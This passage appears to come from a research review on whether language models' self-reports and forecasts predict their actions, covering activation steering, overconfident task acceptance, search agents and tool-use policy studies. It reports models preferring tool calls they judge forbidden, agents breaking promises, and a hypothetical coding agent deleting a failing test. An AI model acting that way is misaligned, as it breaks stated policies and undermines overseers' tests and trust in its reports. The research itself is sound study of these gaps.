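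These studies seem to contradict the intention study, where answers predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. The choice of questions explains part of the difference. When Kocielnik and colleagues asked about the Big Five instead of intentions, with the same models, tasks and conversation, the best correlations on the card game, conformity and honesty fell to between 0.06 and 0.07.

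But a specific question is also closer to an instruction. A statement about turning over cards carefully, if left in the context, suggests how to play the next game much more than a statement about being a cautious person does. Specific questions may therefore have an advantage partly because they influence the behaviour they are meant to measure. When questions and tasks were in separate sessions, the advantage largely disappeared for conformity but remained substantial for honesty. The studies with negative results all asked their questions separately from the tasks, so whether questions and tasks shared a session probably explains as much of the disagreement between studies as the choice of questions does.

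Contreras's results make it unlikely that human vocabulary is the main reason self-reports fail to match later choices. Taubenfeld and colleagues show that asking about the same topic as the choice isn't enough to make them match. The statements in their study still described general habits, while each situation added its own pressures. For example, a coding agent might sincerely report that it respects tests and still delete one when a user is waiting and the test looks broken.

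The studies also make different comparisons. Contreras tested whether models that call themselves cautious are more cautious than other models. The intention study mainly tested whether a single model's behaviour changed along with its answers. A questionnaire could predict differences between models but not changes within one, or the reverse. Kocielnik and colleagues report that differences between models' answers were also associated with differences in their behaviour, and suggest using questionnaires to choose between models. Contreras's larger sample of models gives little support for that, except perhaps for verbosity.

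### Forecasts and preferences in games

In the Trust Game study by Mannekote and colleagues, forecasts of the exact dollar amount a model would send were mostly less accurate for rounds further ahead. The only exception among the three models was Llama 3.1 8B, whose error stayed flat or fell slightly when the partner returned $3 or $5 a round.

The model knew the partner's rule, so an unpredictable partner can't explain the growing error. A more likely cause is that each choice depends on what happened before it. If play had a 10% chance of departing from the forecast in each round, it would still match the forecast after six rounds only 53% of the time. This matters for coding agents, which may take dozens of steps before the choice an experimenter wants to forecast.

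The models also overestimated how much a character's personality would affect their choices in play. When asked for dollar amounts, all three correctly predicted that more open characters would send more money. But their estimates of the share of variation in transfers that openness would explain were too high by 54 to 56 percentage points.

An experimenter can also work out what a model values and use that to predict its choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did this with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Their Preference-Behavior Model assigns a value to each outcome:

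value = m[(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − e × payoff gap + v × environmental outcome

Here m, e and v are the weights on money, equality and the environment. The number a measures altruism, from 0 for an agent that cares only about its own payoff to 1 for one that cares only about its partner's. The model also allows for mistakes, short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating earlier choices, so that a careless agent doesn't automatically look like a selfish one.

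The researchers first estimated these numbers using 15 tests, ten established and five of their own, in which the model made isolated choices, such as how to divide money between itself and someone else. They then used three games with a partner whose strategy was given in the prompt. One game involved paying into a shared pool, another involved contributing to prevent a shared loss, and the third involved using a resource that could run out.

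In the isolated choices, all three models had an altruism of about 0.5, so they cared equally about both payoffs. In every game, it was close to 0. To see what this means, suppose that a player can keep a token or put it into a pool that pays 0.6 tokens to the player and 0.8 to the partner. Leaving aside equality and the environment, and setting m at 1, the two estimates lead to opposite choices:

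| Altruism | Value of keeping the token | Value of contributing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Contribute |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | Keep |

Abels and colleagues used the isolated choices to predict what each model would do in the last round of a game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted, so poor planning doesn't explain the gap.

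In these tests, the models made choices instead of describing themselves as they would in a questionnaire. So a mismatch can occur between two kinds of choice, as well as between what a model says and what it does. The models may treat a bare question about dividing money as a test of generosity, but a game with rules and payoffs as something to win. The study didn't test this explanation, and it used only one wording for each game.

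Choices in one game were a better guide to choices in another. For this comparison, the researchers gave the language models explicit priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They fitted the Preference-Behavior Model to one game and used it unchanged in the others. It usually predicted a language model's action at least as well as assuming that the language model would pursue its instructed priorities perfectly. But the transfer had limits, since language models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.98 in the game about preventing a loss and only 0.42 in the game about a shared resource.

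The UK AI Security Institute has also found that models' preferences predicted the advice they gave and the requests they refused, but not how well they performed in agentic tasks. Advice and refusals both express what a model favours, so they may be more like a stated preference than a long task is. An agent that says it would rather work on something else won't necessarily work less carefully on the program it is given.

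### Steering answers and choices separately

All of these studies compare only models' inputs and outputs, so they can't show whether a model's answers and choices come from the same internal process. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* by changing the internal activity of four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, activation steering, adds a fixed pattern of numbers, or "direction", to the network's activity as it runs. This let them make the same change while a model answered a questionnaire and while it played a game.

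To find a direction for risk-taking, they usually subtracted the network's average activity on risk-avoiding texts from its average on risk-seeking texts. The texts were either instructions for a particular game or descriptions of a person. They found other directions by instead comparing situations in which the model itself tended to take more or less risk. They measured behaviour in the card game and in a game about pumping up a balloon, and measured self-reports with two questionnaires, one on personality and one on risky activities.

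The table gives the median effects, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. The researchers counted an effect as real only if it was above 3.5.

| Source of the direction | Effect on risk-taking | Effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 for personality, 33.4 for risky activities |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
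| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions from descriptions of a person made the models describe themselves as bigger risk-takers but left their play almost unchanged. Directions from the models' own choices changed their play but had little effect on how they described themselves. Only directions from the game instructions affected both, and much of their effect on play seems to have come from wording about quantity, such as "as many cards as possible". When the researchers removed such cues from the directions, 32% of the effect on play remained.

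Kocielnik and colleagues combined a direction that changed a model's behaviour with one that changed its answers, then reversed the one for answers. Reported and actual risk-taking then moved opposite ways in 69% to 89% of combinations, depending on the model.

Telling a model to be agreeable changes its questionnaire answers more than its behaviour. This may be because the instruction affects the process that produces self-descriptions but not the one that produces choices. If so, a match between answers and behaviour is weak evidence that they have a common source. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) points to a similar limit, since steering along directions for Big Five traits had reliable effects in forced-choice tasks but little influence on open-ended text.

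However, the steering study doesn't show that models have a general tendency to take risks that their self-reports miss. Steering directions derived from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. These directions may have encoded something closer to "turn over more cards" than "take more risks", which a questionnaire about risky activities wouldn't be expected to measure. The study also tested only small models and only one tendency, risk-taking.

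The researchers' questionnaires covered personality and activities in general and did not ask the model to predict how many cards it would turn over in the next game. A direct test would steer a model with a direction derived from its own choices, describe the card game and ask how many cards it would turn over. If the forecast rose along with the number of cards the model actually turned over, the forecast would depend on something that also drives the choice, even if the model's answers about its personality stayed the same. If only the number of cards rose, the model would be taking more risks without predicting that it would.

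## What agents forecast and what they do in tool-using tasks

When an agent accepts a task, it commits itself based on a forecast. Most of the forecasts discussed so far were about what a model would choose. Here the agent has to predict whether it can do the work and what resources it will need, and it can't make those predictions come true just by deciding to.

### Accepting work that may fail

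In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts to write short Python programs. A program that worked earned $1, one that failed cost $1, and declining cost nothing. Each model received nine consecutive offers and could see the results of its earlier contracts. For each offer, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers picked tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while a model that accepted exactly the tasks it could do would average 50 cents per offer.

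If a model estimates its chance of success at p, its expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars, so it should accept when p is above 0.5. Every model's average estimate was above 0.5 at both the first and ninth contracts. Given those estimates, the models' decisions were roughly rational, with some aversion to risk. The models did badly because their forecasts were too high, and they look naive in the economists' sense.

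This is one of the few experiments that measure a forecast, a consequential decision based on it, and the result. However, the models gave their estimates and decisions in the same conversation, so the estimates may have influenced the decisions.

Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 went on accepting at almost the same rate and earned about nothing. The models that improved most earned much more, even though they had become only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. An invented example shows how this can happen. A model forecasts 90% for half of the tasks and 70% for the rest, but actually succeeds on 60% and 40% of them. Its forecasts are higher for the easier tasks, but it is so overconfident that it accepts everything, and it earns nothing. If it lowers both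 forecasts by 25 points, it accepts only the easier half and earns 10 cents per offer.

Barkan and colleagues also asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 single-program tasks, with no money at stake. All the models were overconfident, though most gave higher estimates for tasks they could do than for tasks they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at forecasting, but Claude models improved as they became more capable. The researchers turned reasoning off in both experiments because a model that can reason may solve the task before giving its forecast.

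Their third experiment used longer jobs, in which agents tried to fix real software bugs with up to 70 tool calls and gave a new forecast after each call. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the forecasts to improve. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on bugs they went on to fix, but it also rose slowly on bugs they didn't. Models with reasoning turned on did no better than those without. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a coding agent will forecast better halfway through a job than at the start.

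### How long the work will take

The coding agent with a failing test and ten minutes left also has to estimate how long a repair will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed the models on those tasks. The tasks ranged from printing "hello world" to writing a program that matches text patterns.

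| Model | Median ratio of estimate to actual time | Correlation of estimates with actual times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3 7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The two smaller models' estimates are closer on average, but given the correlations, this seems to be luck. OLMo3 overestimated how long easy tasks would take and took more than twice as long as it predicted on the hardest ones. GPT-5 partly predicted which tasks would take longer, but its estimates were closer to the time a person would need than to the time it actually took.

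Models are trained on a great deal of text about how long tasks take people, but they can't observe their own speed. The same reply might take four seconds on one machine and twenty on another. A forecast in tokens or tool calls wouldn't require the model to know its speed, and an experimenter could convert it into minutes.

GPT-5 also seems to judge duration by apparent difficulty. Garikaparthi picked 11 deliberately misleading pairs of tasks, in which the one that looked harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 got only two right. Because he chose the pairs this way, and the times in the example he gives differ by less than a second, the result shows what the model relies on but doesn't measure how often it would be wrong in practice. On randomly chosen pairs, models were nearly always right.

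In six longer tasks with tools, such as debugging a project with several files, the time estimates were off by a factor of five to ten. After tasks that had run for ten minutes, GPT-4o estimated that they had taken 30 seconds.

Errors like these can look like failures of self-control. If the coding agent estimates that a two-minute repair will take fifteen minutes, it may delete the test because it sees no alternative. Removing the delete option would address the wrong problem, since the agent needs a way to measure time. An experimenter can check for this by giving some agents a timer and a record of how long past repairs took.

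### Overconfident about tasks, modest about themselves

In the newest evidence on general ability, however, recent models rated themselves too low. For a quick test published on 5 December 2026, Variengien asked them to estimate their score on an index of general capability from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, gave itself about the same score as Claude Haiku 5.5, which belongs to Anthropic's smallest tier.

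Without a system prompt, the models could identify their family but not their version or tier. Variengien also gave them web access and let them run code to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes happened because a model worked out its training cutoff and concluded that it must be a later release.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models they tested, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were overconfident about coding tasks, while models from late 2026 underestimate their general ability. The same model could make both errors. If it mistakes itself for an older release, it would guess a low index score, but it could still overestimate its chance of fixing a particular bug.

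The direction of the error may also have changed between model generations. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models and found that by September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. The contract experiment is a year old and covers none of the current models, so it needs to be rerun before anyone applies its results to them.

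Training can improve forecasts of success, but in the experiment by Yax and colleagues, models learned to track their real accuracy only late in training, and only on questions similar to those they had practised.

Overconfidence and underconfidence would both distort a test of binding. An overconfident agent's forecast gives it no reason to restrict itself, while an underconfident agent may accept a restriction it doesn't need or turn down work it could have done.

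### Searching on after the results turn useless

Models acted on their estimates in the contract experiment, but *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite in agents that answer questions with a search tool. Each agent had eight actions to find an answer in a small collection of paragraphs. The tool worked in some runs, failed for a while and recovered in others, and returned only irrelevant text in the rest. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful. The question appeared only in the copy, so it couldn't affect the agent's search.

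All seven agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents chose to stop and answer on at most 7% of questions. They could often have answered from memory. When the researchers forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it was right on 114 of 284 questions, but on its own it answered only one of them.

The researchers also tested whether the agents kept going because they expected another search to help. They asked copies of each agent to estimate the chance of success if the agent answered immediately and if it went on. When a model's own estimates favoured answering, Llama 3.1 8B answered 5% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 11% of the time.

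This seems to conflict with the contract experiment, in which models' decisions matched their estimates. In that experiment, a model had to accept or decline right after giving an estimate. In the search task, nobody asked the agent whether to stop, and its estimate was not in its context. The two experiments also used different models, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

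Zhang and colleagues compared agents at the same step, because an agent that stops at a fixed step, or only when its budget runs out, may look as if it is responding to bad results. In one group, every result so far had been useless. In the other, the latest result was useless but an earlier one had helped. An agent that responds to a growing run of useless results should stop more often in the first group. The table shows the percentage-point difference between the groups in how often agents answered.

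| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | −11 | −2 | −6 | −7 |
| Told that it may answer from memory | −16 | −19 | −32 | +1 |
| Also told how many actions remain | −18 | −10 | −20 | 0 |
| Told to answer after five useless results | −31 | +9 | −18 | +8 |
| Shown its running count of useless results | −24 | −14 | −15 | not run |
| Program leaves only "answer" after five useless results | +33 | +37 | +33 | +33 |

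Instructions affected when the agents stopped but mostly didn't make them respond to the evidence. Telling the three smaller models how many actions remained made them answer, usually with their last action. When the researchers doubled the budget, these agents searched for twice as long, with no more success.

The last row is almost guaranteed to be positive because the program does the stopping. More importantly, enforcing the rule helped every model when the tool was failing. Averaged over all tool conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50% to 60%. For Qwen2.5 7B, though, stating the budget raised success more than the rule did. The test also suited the rule, since a tool that recovered always did so after at most three failures, so waiting for five did little harm.

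The researchers had chosen their comparison after seeing some results, so they preregistered it before repeating the experiment on 300 new questions, and they found the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without prompting.

The enforced rule works like a binding option because it prevents the agent from searching again, but Zhang and colleagues imposed it instead of offering it as a choice. A simple extension would be to ask each agent beforehand whether it will stop after five useless results, then let it accept or decline the rule. An agent that correctly forecasts its own behaviour should want the rule if it cares about getting the answer right.

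### Calling an action forbidden and preferring it

The gap between what agents say and what they do can involve broken rules as well as effort wasted on searching too long. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models simulated workplace scenarios in which a tool call was possible but broke a stated policy, such as a requirement for consent. They presented each scenario in two ways, once asking whether to allow or block the call and once asking which call to make next.

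In 16 of 60 test scenarios, Qwen3 32B correctly judged a tool call forbidden but still gave it a higher probability than the alternatives combined. Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 35 scenarios and Gemma 3 27B in all 60. The models didn't reason first or carry out the call, so the figures may not match what working agents would do.

Chen and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that information about the rule is lost by the time the network chooses. They trained a simple classifier to recognise forbidden calls from internal activity recorded while the network was judging. The classifier still worked well above chance on activity recorded while the network was choosing, so the information was available.

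The researchers then changed the models' activity directly. A change that pushed the models strongly towards answering "block" moved their choice of action only 1% to 4% as much as a change designed to affect that choice. The researchers also tested this within one continuous text, in which the model first gave the judgment "block" and later chose an action. The change to the judgment affected the later choice no more than a random change did. The previous section described a similar separation for risk-taking.

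However, when the prompt included a cue to block the call, the models' preferences shifted strongly. A judgment can therefore affect the action when it appears as text, even if the internal activity that produced it has little influence of its own.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports a gap of this kind in a much more capable model. When asked separately, the model often said that an action it took in replays of the scenario was harmful. A model that correctly identifies harm when asked may never check for it during the task.

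### Does a change of belief explain a change of choice?

The experiments on searching and blocking compare a judgment with the action that follows. Okcu and colleagues tracked both judgment and action in their grid experiment while the model was still deciding, by forcing it to name a direction at many points in its written reasoning.

In 753 decisions, the model announced a direction at some point in its written reasoning. Its preference had almost always settled before then, typically about 500 tokens earlier, when a reader would still have thought the choice was open.

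To see whether the model changed its mind because it had corrected a mistake, the researchers asked it questions about its situation at the same points, such as whether it was holding the key. The model's preferred direction changed 682 times. At least one of its six answers about its situation went from wrong to right or from right to wrong in only 14 of those cases. In three other cases, the model correctly reported a wall in its path and walked into it.

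Beliefs may still matter despite this result. The model could see the whole grid and already answered 83% of the questions correctly, so it had few mistakes to correct. It may have changed its view of which route was shorter, but these six questions didn't cover that. Its answers also gave some warning that a good choice was about to get worse.

Words in the reasoning had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if its original choice had a probability below 0.7. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, the model switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference less than 10% of the time.

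This fits the effect of the "block" cue. However, when Zhang and colleagues put a running count of useless results into the context, it didn't make their agents stop based on the evidence. The difference may be that the added sentence and the cue each point to a particular choice, whereas an agent has to draw its own conclusion from a count. If so, a forecast left in the context should affect an agent more when it is worded as "I will repair the code" than as "I delete tests in 30% of sessions".

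### Two readings of the gap

Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that the part of an AI that talks to users doesn't control the part that writes code. He is a longtime writer on the dangers of AI and formed this view while using models that were commercially available in August 2026. He compares the talking part to Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who passed on reassurances that he probably believed and learned of Germany's invasion only hours before it began. On this reading, a coding agent that says it will repair the code can be wrong without lying.

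The opposing essay, *A Case for LLMs as Self-Predictors*, holds that models act to fit their predictions of themselves. Chopra (2026), in *Modern LLMs have tiny GPTs hidden inside them*, summarises one reason to think that models have such predictions. The internet now contains a lot of text written by language models, so a model trained to predict that text benefits from learning how language models behave. If it then writes by predicting what a model like itself would write next, its predictions of itself help determine what it does.

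The two readings lead to different expectations about forecasts and binding offers.

| Test | If the talking part doesn't control the acting part | If models act to fit their self-predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast in a separate session | Sounds like the model's stated values and often misses the choice | Tends to match the choice, because one self-image produces both |
| Forecast planted in the context | Has little effect on a long task | Pulls the choice towards it |
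| Promise that nobody enforces | Often fails | Holds if the model expects to keep it |
| Offer to remove an option | The answer reveals little about later lapses | Agents that expect to lapse see a reason to accept |
| Option actually removed | Prevents lapses that the agent didn't foresee | Adds little for agents that expect to behave well |

The search experiment, the forbidden tool calls and the institute's replays all fit the first reading. The broken promises in Shi and colleagues' games support it less strongly, because many of those agents had privately planned to break them.

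The contract experiment fits the second reading better, because the models' decisions followed their forecasts of success. The added sentences in the grid experiment also fit it better, although any system that continues text might respond to them, even one with no picture of itself. The search results can fit too, because an agent that has just searched six times may predict from its own record that it will search a seventh time.

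Two other results count against a strong version of the second reading. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' forecasts of their own tendencies fit other models almost as well as they fit the models that made them. And Claude Fable 5.2 rates itself about level with Haiku 5.5 but doesn't perform at that level. A defender could reply that the self-image that guides a model isn't the one it reports, but then asking the model for a forecast would reveal little about the self-image that guides it.

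The search task could distinguish between the two readings. The experimenter would tell some agents that in earlier sessions they nearly always answered after five useless results, and tell others that they nearly always kept searching. Both groups would then choose whether to accept the enforced rule, and the experimenter would observe how long the agents not bound by it searched. If models act to fit their self-predictions, the first group should stop earlier. If Yudkowsky is right, what agents are told about earlier sessions may change which of them accept the rule, but both groups should search for about the same length of time.
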